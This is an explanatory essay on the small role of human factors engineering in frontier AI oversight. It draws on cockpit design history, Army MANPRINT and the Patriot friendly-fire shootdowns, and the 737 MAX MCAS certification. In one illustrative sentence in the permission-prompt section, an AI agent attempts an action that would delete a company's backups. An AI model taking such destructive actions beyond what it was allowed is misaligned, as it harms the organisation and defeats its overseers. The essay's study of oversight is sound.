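# Why human factors engineering has so little presence in frontier AI safety work

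## What do human factors engineers do?

Human factors engineers design and test systems to fit human abilities and limits. Their field, also called ergonomics, includes psychologists as well as engineers, and they work on aircraft cockpits, weapons, medical devices and power plant control rooms. The profession is small, and its largest association has a little over 3,000 members, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership*. The field is relevant to AI because frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, depend on people to watch those models, judge what they do and stop them when necessary.

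### From pilot error to cockpit design

In 1943, some US Army Air Forces pilots were landing safely and then retracting the wheels. They had meant to retract the flaps, the hinged surfaces on the wings that help an aircraft fly slowly. Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, investigated. According to *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997), he saw at once that the wheel and flap controls in the P-47, B-17 and B-25 were side by side and were identical switches or nearly identical levers. In the C-47, a transport, the two controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake. Mechanics attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of one control and a wedge to the other on several types of aircraft, and the error stopped. Roscoe wrote largely from memory and gives no crash counts, so the size of the effect is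 uncertain. The C-47 comparison still suggests that the design of the controls contributed to the error, because pilots in the same air force made it in other aircraft but not in the C-47.

Better documentation came after the war, when Paul Fitts, who ran the new psychology branch at Wright Field, and Captain Richard Jones collected pilots' accounts of 460 errors in using controls. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) quotes their description of the custom they were arguing against, in which engineers were responsible for mechanical failures and the people in charge of selection and training were responsible for pilots' errors. This left nobody responsible for a lever that pilots confused with the one next to it. Fitts and Jones reported that practically all pilots, whatever their experience or skill, sometimes made errors with cockpit controls, and concluded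 that better design and placement would make such errors much rarer. A postwar newspaper story headlined *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, apparently about the same study, reported that half the errors consisted of operating the wrong control, and that confusion of flaps and wheels alone accounted for one in eight errors.

For the Aero Medical Laboratory's companion report on instruments, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), Fitts and Jones interviewed 100 pilots, sent out printed forms and sorted 270 accounts of misread instruments into nine categories. Thirty-six pilots described misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. They made this mistake because the altimeter had three pointers on one face, which its designers had used to show 40,000 feet in steps of 20 on a small dial. One B-29 pilot, practising night landings, flew his whole approach 1,000 feet lower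 than he thought and hit a field short of the runway.

Pilots volunteered these recollections anonymously, so they show which errors pilots remembered but not how often each error happened. Fitts and Jones also acknowledged that they had begun by assuming that many "pilot errors" were really due to design. Still, 125 of the 270 errors happened to first pilots and only 48 to cadets. Experience had therefore not removed the problem, and more training of the same kind was unlikely to. The figures don't show that first pilots were worse than cadets, since first pilots may well have flown more hours.

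This work led to the principle of changing the design before blaming the operator. The Cognitive Science Society's *Building better cockpits* describes this as asking what caused an error instead of who caused it. *Lectures on Men and Machines*, by Chapanis, Garner and colleagues (1947), gives a much older example. In 1795 the head of the Greenwich Observatory dismissed an assistant for timing the passage of stars about half a second late. Decades later the astronomer Bessel compared skilled observers and found that no two of them agreed, and astronomers gradually changed their method of measurement. Chapanis and his colleagues warned their audience of naval engineers that machines demanding superhuman performance would fail, and said that the new procedure was to design a plane that suited the pilot rather than find a pilot who suited the plane, as had been done before.

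The idea also applies reasonably well outside aviation. A later study, *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989), applied the 1947 categories of pilot error to people driving cars and using computers. The categories for control errors carried over, but those for errors in reading instruments fit less well.

### The working concepts

A human factors engineer typically starts with what a system has to achieve. In Roscoe's description, the engineer lists the functions this goal requires and decides whether a person or a machine would perform each one more reliably and cheaply. The engineer then designs the displays, controls and procedures, and after that plans how to select and train operators. Roscoe adds that machines should monitor people rather than the reverse, because people are "poor watchkeepers". He says this idea was once radical but became a cornerstone of system design.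 Human oversight of AI mostly does the opposite by having a person monitor a machine, and several human factors concepts describe what tends to go wrong in that arrangement.

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person compared with the attention and time that person has. A driver has a higher workload when joining a busy motorway while a child shouts from the back seat than when driving on an empty road. Automation does not always reduce workload when people need it to. Nelson, Byers and colleagues, who investigated pilot errors in highly automated aircraft for NASA, reported that automation cut workload mainly in quiet periods such as cruise, but could add to it at busy times, such as when a new landing clearance arrived during descent.

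People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they keep watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. A lifeguard who has watched a calm pool for two hours is more likely to miss a struggling swimmer than one who has just sat down. Psychologists have studied this effect in experiments since the 1940s.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a system, what that means and what will happen next. A driver has all three parts if they see brake lights three cars ahead, realise that the traffic is stopping and expect the next car to brake.

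Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid says without enough checking. For example, a writer might let a spell checker change a client's surname to a common noun. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable the system is. Someone who plans a picnic around tomorrow's forecast but ignores the forecast for the week after next has well-calibrated trust in a weather app. Trust can be too low or too high, and asking people how they feel is not enough to measure it.

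Researchers disagree about how well anyone can measure some of these things. Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma argued in 2024 that the field relies on invalid constructs, including situation awareness and a common workload questionnaire. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, replied with a meta-analysis of 243 studies by Endsley, a leading advocate of situation awareness. In 89% of the studies that used objective measures, situation awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. Taken at face value, that correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation in performance, which makes the measure useful but far from a substitute for directly testing whether people catch the errors that matter.

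### Two neighbouring fields

Human factors engineering differs from user experience research, which mostly aims to make products easy to use and appealing. Software companies, including AI labs, employ many user experience researchers, so people may assume these companies already do human factors work. Alignment research, which tries to make AI models behave as their developers intend, is even less similar to human factors engineering because it focuses on the model rather than the person using it.

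Permission prompts illustrate how human factors engineering differs from user experience research and alignment research. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, with little step-by-step instruction. A permission prompt is the request it shows its user before acting. A user experience researcher will mostly want to know whether people find the prompt clear and how much it annoys them. A human factors engineer will want to know whether a tired user who has approved two hundred harmless requests will notice that the next one would delete the company's backups. An alignment researcher tries to build an agent that would not attempt the deletion.

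Human factors engineering overlaps with user experience research. Practitioners in both fields watch people use things, and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society itself makes a commercial case for user-centred design. The fields differ mainly in what they count as failure. A prompt that users like and click through in half a second without reading is convenient but may be unsafe.

### Five jobs in overseeing AI

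Human oversight, the arrangements by which people watch an AI system, judge what it does, and can stop or correct it, is not one task. At the labs and among their customers it includes at least five jobs:

1. Approving an agent's actions. A user reads a permission prompt and allows the action or refuses it.
2. Reviewing alerts from automated monitors. Software, which may itself be an AI model, scans the activity of agents or users and flags what looks suspicious, and an analyst decides which flags are real.
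3. Reviewing code that an AI system wrote, before it goes into a product or into the lab's own tools.
4. Rating outputs used in training. A rater compares answers and marks the better one, and the lab then trains the model towards the answers that raters preferred.
5. Deciding on release. Managers and safety staff look at test results and settle whether a model goes out, and with what safeguards.

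These jobs are prone to different problems. The vigilance decrement is an obvious worry for an analyst with a long queue of false alarms. It hardly applies to a release committee that meets a few times a year. The committee's members are more likely to have poor situation awareness, because they know the model largely through summaries other people wrote. A rater's mistake does no visible damage at the time, but if many raters make the same one, the lab may train it into the model.

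### What makes oversight effective

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework broad enough to cover such different jobs. It grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, whose participants came from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. The paper defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a person present is not enough. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned people to the role and trained them for it, so an ordinary user who clicks through permission prompts often wouldn't qualify.

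Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person has to notice that an output is wrong while the system continues as if it were right. In synergy, the person and system together do better than either would alone. This requires the person to override bad outputs and leave good ones alone, since rejecting sound work adds a different kind of risk.

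Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, which means picking out meaningful cues from irrelevant ones. They set three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervening, which can be applied to a permission prompt. For monitoring, the prompt must contain the information that reveals the danger, and the user must notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervening, the user must have the authority, skill and willingness to refuse, and refusing must still be able to prevent the harm without consequences the user can't accept. If any one of these conditions fails, the prompt may give no protection, however diligent the user is about the other four.

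The framework also sorts oversight into layers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm, and includes approving an agent's actions and much code review. Systemic oversight changes the AI system or how people use it, so it includes rating outputs for training. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A release decision may fall under both systemic and compliance oversight, depending on whether the lab is bound by any outside rule.

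Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that neither of the two designated overseers would take responsibility. But the exercise was a structured reflection on each case and did not measure whether harm fell, so it is limited as evidence for the framework. Gaube and colleagues also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made of many interacting agents. By "human factors" they mean only the knowledge, skills, motivation and behaviour of the overseers, and they class interfaces as technical and available time as organisational. A human factors engineer would regard all of these as part of the job.

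*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "oversight" more narrowly, for review afterwards or for policy and governance, and reserves "control" for operational measures before or during a system's operation. Approving an agent's action would usually count as control under these definitions. The paper insists on the distinction because vague requirements make it easy to put a person into a process merely "to check a box", in a system that nobody built to act on that person's judgment. This warning applies under either definition of oversight, and the broader one has the advantage of covering all five jobs.

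### Profession, methods and authority

The claim that human factors is absent from an organisation can mean three things. The profession is absent if nobody there is trained in human factors or employed to do it. Its methods are absent if nobody, under any job title, measures workload or runs validation tests, which check whether representative users can safely do realistic tasks with a finished design. Its authority is absent if the results of this work cannot delay or change a product.

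A count of job titles could miss human factors methods that are in use. Endsley and Sasangohar acknowledge that many engineers and managers have never heard of the profession, and that the press often reports its research under another name. They also describe its principles spreading into robotics, computer science and what some researchers call human-centred AI. A company can also employ specialists without giving them authority. Research on how automation affects drivers is extensive, but, as Endsley and Sasangohar point out, US law does not require a car's automated features to pass a regulator's tests before they go on the road, so a carmaker can overrule its specialists. By contrast, regulators in aviation, medical devices and nuclear power have detailed design guidance and processes for checking, before approval, that developers test their products appropriately. Endsley and Sasangohar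 are defending their own profession and have an interest in blaming weak regulation for its failures, but the legal requirements differ regardless of their view.

Hiring human factors engineers is enough only if they have the authority to change a product or delay its release. Without that authority, a lab could hire fifty of them and still release the same product on the same day. Fitts and Jones were in a similar position in 1947. They had the expertise and the data, and their report on instruments ended by recommending that the Air Force laboratories responsible for the equipment review ten suggestions for better design, but the recommendation did not require the laboratories to change anything.

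## What role do human factors specialists have in defence?

Since the 1980s, the US armed forces' rules for buying weapons have included human factors work. Frontier AI labs have no equivalent rules. The military rules give specialists a role in most large programmes, but do much less to ensure that anyone acts on their findings.

### MANPRINT and the Comanche helicopter

The Army started its Manpower and Personnel Integration programme, MANPRINT, in 1984 to make designers think about soldiers before settling a system's main features. *Making MANPRINT Count in the Acquisition Process* (Metzler and Lewis, 1989) lists six domains: human factors engineering, manpower (how many people a system needs), personnel (what skills and aptitudes they need), training, system safety and health hazards.

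MANPRINT had most influence when the Army made it a condition of a contract. For the engine of the Comanche, a reconnaissance and attack helicopter, the Army told bidders that their designs must not require more people or greater skill. Booher (1997), in *Human Factors Integration*, reports that the winning engine needed no torque wrenches and cut the training burden by as much as 40% compared with similar engines. The Army set no such condition for the rotor blade. The manufacturer Boeing-Sikorsky's design met the specification, but its MANPRINT and logistics staff thought the blade would be hard to maintain and transport. The company was still competing for the contract and was reluctant to pay for work nobody required. The staff persisted, and the redesign took 395 hours and, by Booher's estimate, probably cost under $50,000. A later analysis estimated that it would save about $150 million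 over the helicopter's life.

The best-known claim for MANPRINT is that it would save $3.29 billion on the Comanche over 20 years. Minninger, Skonieczny and Yawn calculated this figure in 1995 from records kept by the contractor and the Army's Comanche office. Manpower made up $2.67 billion of the total, personnel and training $0.44 billion, and safety $0.18 billion. They also projected that the new design would prevent 91 deaths and 116 disabling injuries. Minninger was not a neutral judge, because he had been the Comanche's assistant programme manager for MANPRINT, according to an Army profile, *Army manpower estimate expert brings Human Systems Integration, veteran knowledge*.

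The method is a bigger problem than the authorship. The calculation compared the Comanche with the old Kiowa and Cobra helicopters it was going to replace. Any newer aircraft might have been cheaper to run, so the comparison should have been with a new helicopter designed without MANPRINT. Booher concedes that the analysis could not always separate MANPRINT's effect from that of logistics and reliability work. The Comanche's maintenance hours came from the Army's requirements, not from measurements. Booher also gives two returns on investment, 44 to 1 and 122 to 1, because the higher one leaves out the cost of MANPRINT work during design.

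Nobody can check the forecast against a real fleet, because the Army cancelled the Comanche in February 2004 after investing about $8 billion, as *Comanche Grounded* (2004) reported. The full $3.29 billion forecast would have been only about 7% of the projected cost of acquiring the helicopters, which *Defense Acquisition* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, put at $48 billion.

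Booher's figure of $268.8 million for the Apache Longbow helicopter is also weak. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, estimated that five design corrections saved $16.8 million. Booher's figure is exactly 16 times that, which is the result if all 80 corrections are assumed to be worth as much as those five. But a summary of the study calls the five "high payoff", so the other 75 were probably worth less. The individual corrections are more convincing than the totals. For example, the crew's seats were meant to collapse in a crash to absorb its force, and specialists noticed that new brackets would prevent this. The fix cost less than $10,000.

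### The rules in force in 2026

The Pentagon later adopted the Army's approach for all the services under the name human systems integration. Federal law requires the Secretary of Defense to coordinate and manage it throughout the department's acquisition programmes, and DoD Instruction 5000.95, issued in April 2022, sets the policy. The instruction makes programme managers responsible for the work and covers much the same domains as MANPRINT, plus living conditions and survivability.

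A directive quoted in guidance from the Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since 2025, requires planning to begin in the early stages of a programme. During engineering, *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2020) requires programmes to try out features repeatedly with end users under defined operational conditions. The programme manager's engineering staff must also make sure that the programme identifies and manages human systems integration risks throughout its life. The programme writes a systems engineering plan with a part on specialty engineering, where human factors would normally appear, but the official who approves the plan can waive that part.

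Contractors do most of the detailed analysis. Risser and Lacson (2015) list two military standards that guide them. MIL-STD-46855 covers the process, in which the contractor decides which functions to give to people and which to machines, analyses the operators' tasks and workload, and tests the design with users. MIL-STD-1472 contains design criteria, such as the spacing of controls and the legibility of displays. SAE6906A, a broader standard from the engineering standards body SAE (2023), covers human systems integration from design to disposal. These standards bind a contractor only as far as the contract cites them, and SAE expects programmes to tailor its requirements to the type and complexity of the system. Some tailoring is sensible, since a field radio needs less analysis than a cockpit, but it also gives a programme that is short of time a legitimate way to drop work.

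The programme office reviews the contractor's analyses, and military testers later try the system with soldiers. A senior official called the milestone decision authority then decides whether the programme can enter its next phase. Human factors specialists can report a serious risk to this official but have no veto. The department does not seem to require a professional qualification for this work, since the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Systems Integration Policy Statement* recommends requiring certification for anyone who oversees it.

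Recent acquisition reforms have left the policy in place. The Department of War's official list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, has entries up to 28 August 2026 and still includes Instruction 5000.95, with no amendments since 2022. But the reforms push hard for speed. The department's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* aims to bring more companies into building military equipment, and a November 2025 memorandum, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, overhauls how the services set requirements so that new weapons arrive sooner. Faster programmes could leave out early human factors analysis even if the duty to do it remains, because officials can already waive or tailor so much of that duty.

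### The Patriot shootdowns

The Army had been doing MANPRINT work on its Patriot air and missile defence system for almost two decades when Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains that the software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft's transponder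 should have answered an electronic challenge and identified the Tornado as friendly, but the transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about.

The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the identification challenge and got no reply. The battery didn't have the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Much of its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew knew little about other traffic in the area.

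The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's human factors assessment of the shootdowns, puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The longer figure is probably better, because the British inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

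Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that Patriot could track targets automatically but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how this precaution contributed to the second shootdown. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre believed they were dealing with an Iraqi missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then found a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and shot it down.

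The mistake resembles the confusion of wheel and flap controls in 1943. The director gave an order that would have been harmless in one mode but launched a missile in the other, and either did not know or did not remember which mode the batteries were in. An Army board recommended a reprimand, which Hawley thought unwarranted because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do. US Central Command's investigation of the Tornado case also found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

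The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Patriot engaged all nine that threatened defended areas and probably stopped every one. The board blamed the shootdowns of friendly aircraft first on the military's electronic identification system, which had also performed poorly in training exercises, and second on air defence units' failure to share what they knew. Its third criticism was that Patriot's design and crew training relied on largely automatic operation and trust in the software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine ballistic missile engagements, so even a very small rate of false alarms could kill friendly aircrew. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays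 and training to support it.

Human factors failures were therefore only part of the cause. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado and concluded that a working transponder would have prevented it. But operators are there largely to catch such failures, and the Army had not prepared its crews to do so.

### Why the specialists did not prevent them

After the shootdowns, an Army manager asked Hawley's team how 20 years of MANPRINT work could have missed these problems. The team reviewed the old assessments and found the specialists partly to blame. As engineers added automation to Patriot, the crew's job changed from operating the system to supervising it, but the specialists kept assessing controls, display symbols and users' opinions as if the crew still worked the system by hand. Hawley wrote that his own community had "missed the elephants in the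 middle of the room", by which he meant the crews' shrinking ability to supervise the system and their need for much greater expertise.

Decision makers also disregarded problems found in testing. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army assumed that operators would compensate and never tested whether they could. According to Hawley, officials usually dismissed human performance problems as training issues for units to deal with later, and most of these problems never got any attention. The Army's test rules made this easier by treating soldiers' performance as part of "supportability" rather than as part of how well the system worked.

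Hawley says that he warned against relying on the automatic mode in 1992, without success. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and was poorly suited to the crowded airspace where Patriot operates. One of the Army's investigators later told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. The paper was not published until 2005, so it is hard to judge how specific the warning was. But *Research Directions for Humans In Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) shows that he was at least studying the subject for the Army nine years before the war.

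A test of new Patriot software in 2006 is better evidence that specialists lacked influence, because the Army already knew from three deaths in Iraq what could go wrong. Hawley's team, the official MANPRINT evaluator, warned that the crews' training was inadequate. Crews in the test again shot down friendly aircraft, and many of the human performance problems seen in Iraq reappeared. Hawley reports that the request to release the software mostly left out these results.

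By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley noted that training was not much longer and that soldiers still left these jobs before becoming proficient. Policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in his experience developers and users would say they had met this requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Other systems have similar problems. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg also mistook a friendly jet, a Navy F/A-18, for a missile and shot it down. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many issues, some of them systemic.

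### Research on human-AI teams

Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written. Software that learns from data is harder to supervise, because even its developers may not be able to predict when it will fail. A National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine committee studied the problem for the Air Force in a 2022 report, *Human-AI Teaming*. It expected AI to need human supervision for the foreseeable future but found that much of the knowledge this requires was missing. Researchers lacked good models for predicting how well a person and an AI system would perform together, and needed better measures of trust and situation awareness. The committee also wanted research on training, on making an AI system's behaviour clear enough for people to act in time, and on adapting human systems integration to AI.

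Since then, progress has been easier to see in standards than in these research gaps. SAE revised its standard in December 2023. The department has also adopted human readiness levels, a scale of how ready a technology is for its users. The scale can show that a programme has not tested whether operators notice an AI system's errors, but someone still has to design that test.

The department is trying to adopt AI much faster. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth directed it to become an "AI-first" fighting force and called the transformation a race. Congress's auditors had already found that it lacked department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. A programme manager who buys an AI system must still plan for the people who will operate it, but has fewer proven methods for doing so than a cockpit designer has.

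## What role do human factors specialists have in certifying aircraft?

A regulator must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, and the manufacturer has to show, among other things, that pilots can use the cockpit safely. Human factors evidence therefore carries more weight than it does in defence, where officials can tailor or waive much of the work. Yet the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and one crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

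The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes this as a review of engineering data, with inspections and tests. The U.S. Code requires the FAA's administrator to investigate every application and to carry out, or require the applicant to carry out, any tests the administrator considers necessary for safety. Most airliners must meet the standards in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers aeroplanes with 20 or more seats or a maximum takeoff weight above 19,000 pounds.

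### What a manufacturer must show

Part 25 has long covered matters such as where controls go and how many crew members an aircraft needs. But *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), an FAA advisory circular, acknowledged that manufacturers had little or no guidance on designing for pilots' limits and errors. The circular explains how to comply with section 25.1302, which the FAA added to Part 25 in May 2013 to reduce pilots' errors and help pilots detect and manage the errors they still make.

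The rule applies to the equipment pilots use from their seats to fly the aircraft. The manufacturer must show that trained, qualified pilots can safely do every task the equipment is for, both with each item alone and with all of it together. The eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, the government's online text of the rule, contains four requirements:

- Pilots must have the controls and information they need for their tasks.
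- The controls and information must be clear, unambiguous and usable in the time available. Where safety depends on it, pilots must also be able to tell what effect their actions have had.
- The equipment must behave predictably and let pilots intervene.
- As far as practicable, the equipment must help pilots manage the errors that are reasonably likely in service.

The matching wheel and flap levers that confused pilots in 1943 would be hard to defend under this rule. The requirement on errors doesn't cover malicious or reckless acts, acts under threat of violence, or errors of skill in flying by hand. Reviewers questioned the last exclusion after the 737 MAX crashes.

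The circular gives practical advice on errors. On many aircraft, for example, pilots cannot reconnect a generator drive in flight after disconnecting it, so the switch has a guard. But the FAA warns manufacturers against adding too many protections, because pilots who find them a nuisance may work around them.

### How a manufacturer proves it

The manufacturer starts by listing the systems pilots interact with and the tasks they do with each. It then judges how novel and complex each system is and how closely it connects with others, and agrees with the FAA on which systems need extra scrutiny. The FAA expects stronger evidence for systems that are more novel, complex or connected. The amount of human factors testing therefore depends heavily on how the manufacturer first describes a system.

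If a cursor control is identical to one in an approved aircraft, a written statement of similarity may be enough. Drawings and calculations can show that pilots have a clear view out of the windows. For other questions, such as whether pilots between 1.58 and 1.91 metres tall can reach every control, the manufacturer runs evaluations in which people try the design in a mock-up, a simulator or an aircraft. Formal tests are stricter because the equipment must match the design awaiting approval and an FAA official must be present. They can take place in a laboratory, a simulator or the air. Flight tests are the most realistic, but their conditions are the hardest to control, and some failures are too dangerous to try in flight.

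Statements of similarity save unnecessary work, but the circular advises caution with them because two features that worked well in different aircraft may be incompatible in the same cockpit. Manufacturers still have a financial reason to prefer the lighter methods. When Europe's regulator, EASA, proposed its own version of the rule, Airbus objected to Europe acting before the United States and said that human factors demonstrations were "usually heavy and costly".

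### The regulator's own specialists

The FAA has its own human factors specialists, who work on certification alongside its engineers and test pilots. The advisory circular is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another way to comply. But the FAA can reject the manufacturer's evidence and require more, or require a design change. The agency holds this power, so its specialists have to persuade the officials who decide whether the aircraft complies.

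The FAA's certification organisation had "very few" human factors specialists nationwide, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The report came from the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel that the FAA set up after the MAX crashes, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

The FAA also delegates much of its work to manufacturers. Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 people who could approve documents and judge compliance for the FAA. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme. JATR considered delegation acceptable if the regulator stays closely enough involved, but it doubted that this office had enough experienced people. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing the FAA's work.

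### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

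MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots could stop or reverse MCAS's movement of the stabiliser with the switches on their control wheels that adjust its position, or trim. But if the measured angle of attack remained high after the pilots used the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

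Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to low speeds. In its review before the MAX returned to service, the FAA (2022) listed three safety issues with the original design: it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, could repeat its commands, and had too much authority over the stabiliser.

### Four seconds to respond

Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about pilots when it assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake:

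- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal flight controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, for example by re-trimming.
- Trained crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's regulations and guidance.

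The FAA's guidance also helped define "immediately". It told test pilots to wait before correcting a fault, to allow for the time an ordinary pilot would need, usually one second to recognise the fault and three more to react. JATR found that manufacturers seemed to have turned this instruction for test pilots into a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds. On this reasoning, a pilot should have had no trouble overcoming it. The automatic movements recorded at the start of the accident sequences lasted nine or ten seconds, which at the same rate is about two and a half degrees.

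JATR found no studies that supported the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time dates back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In several FAA studies, private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. Those pilots may be slower than airline crews, but a NASA study of working airline pilots also found response times much longer than those in the guidance, even for events the pilots expected. Test pilots also have an advantage over airline pilots, because they know which fault is coming and how to correct it.

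The assumption affected the hazard rating in the safety assessment. Manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and more severe ratings bring stricter safety requirements. Boeing rated a mistaken MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it expected pilots to respond in time. It expected that the failure could reduce control or increase the crew's workload, but not destroy the aircraft. MCAS therefore only had to meet the requirements for a major hazard. JATR noted that it lacked protections such as comparing several sensors or limiting how far it could move the stabiliser.

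Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it moved the simulated stabiliser directly instead of simulating a fault that would cause MCAS to activate. The pilots felt heavier controls and saw the nose drop and the trim wheel turn. They did not get the other warnings that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor would set off. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to the stabiliser's movement, whatever the cause.

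Boeing also reasoned that several mistaken activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim after each. The NTSB reports that after Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, pilots evaluated the change in a simulator and Boeing kept the same hazard rating. JATR, however, found no documented safety analysis of any software version that included the low-speed values. Both accounts could be right if Boeing ran the simulator sessions but never wrote them up as a formal analysis.

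### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the nose came up for takeoff, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the wing may be about to lose lift. The airspeed and altitude readings on the captain's side differed from those on the first officer's. The crew asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed.

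Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots countered it with their trim switches, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each movement except the last few, which they only partly reversed, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

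A different crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight, with the same sensor fault, and had landed safely. After several MCAS activations, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. This crew showed that pilots could recover from the failure, but they did not diagnose it at the first activation, although Boeing had assumed that pilots would.

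Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook, a general caution alert came on, and the speed and altitude readings again disagreed. After two MCAS activations, the crew discussed and used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column.

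With the electric trim off, the crew could adjust the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, which JATR noted is harder at high speed and when the aircraft is far out of trim. The flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that the crew had turned it back on. MCAS activated again five seconds after those inputs.

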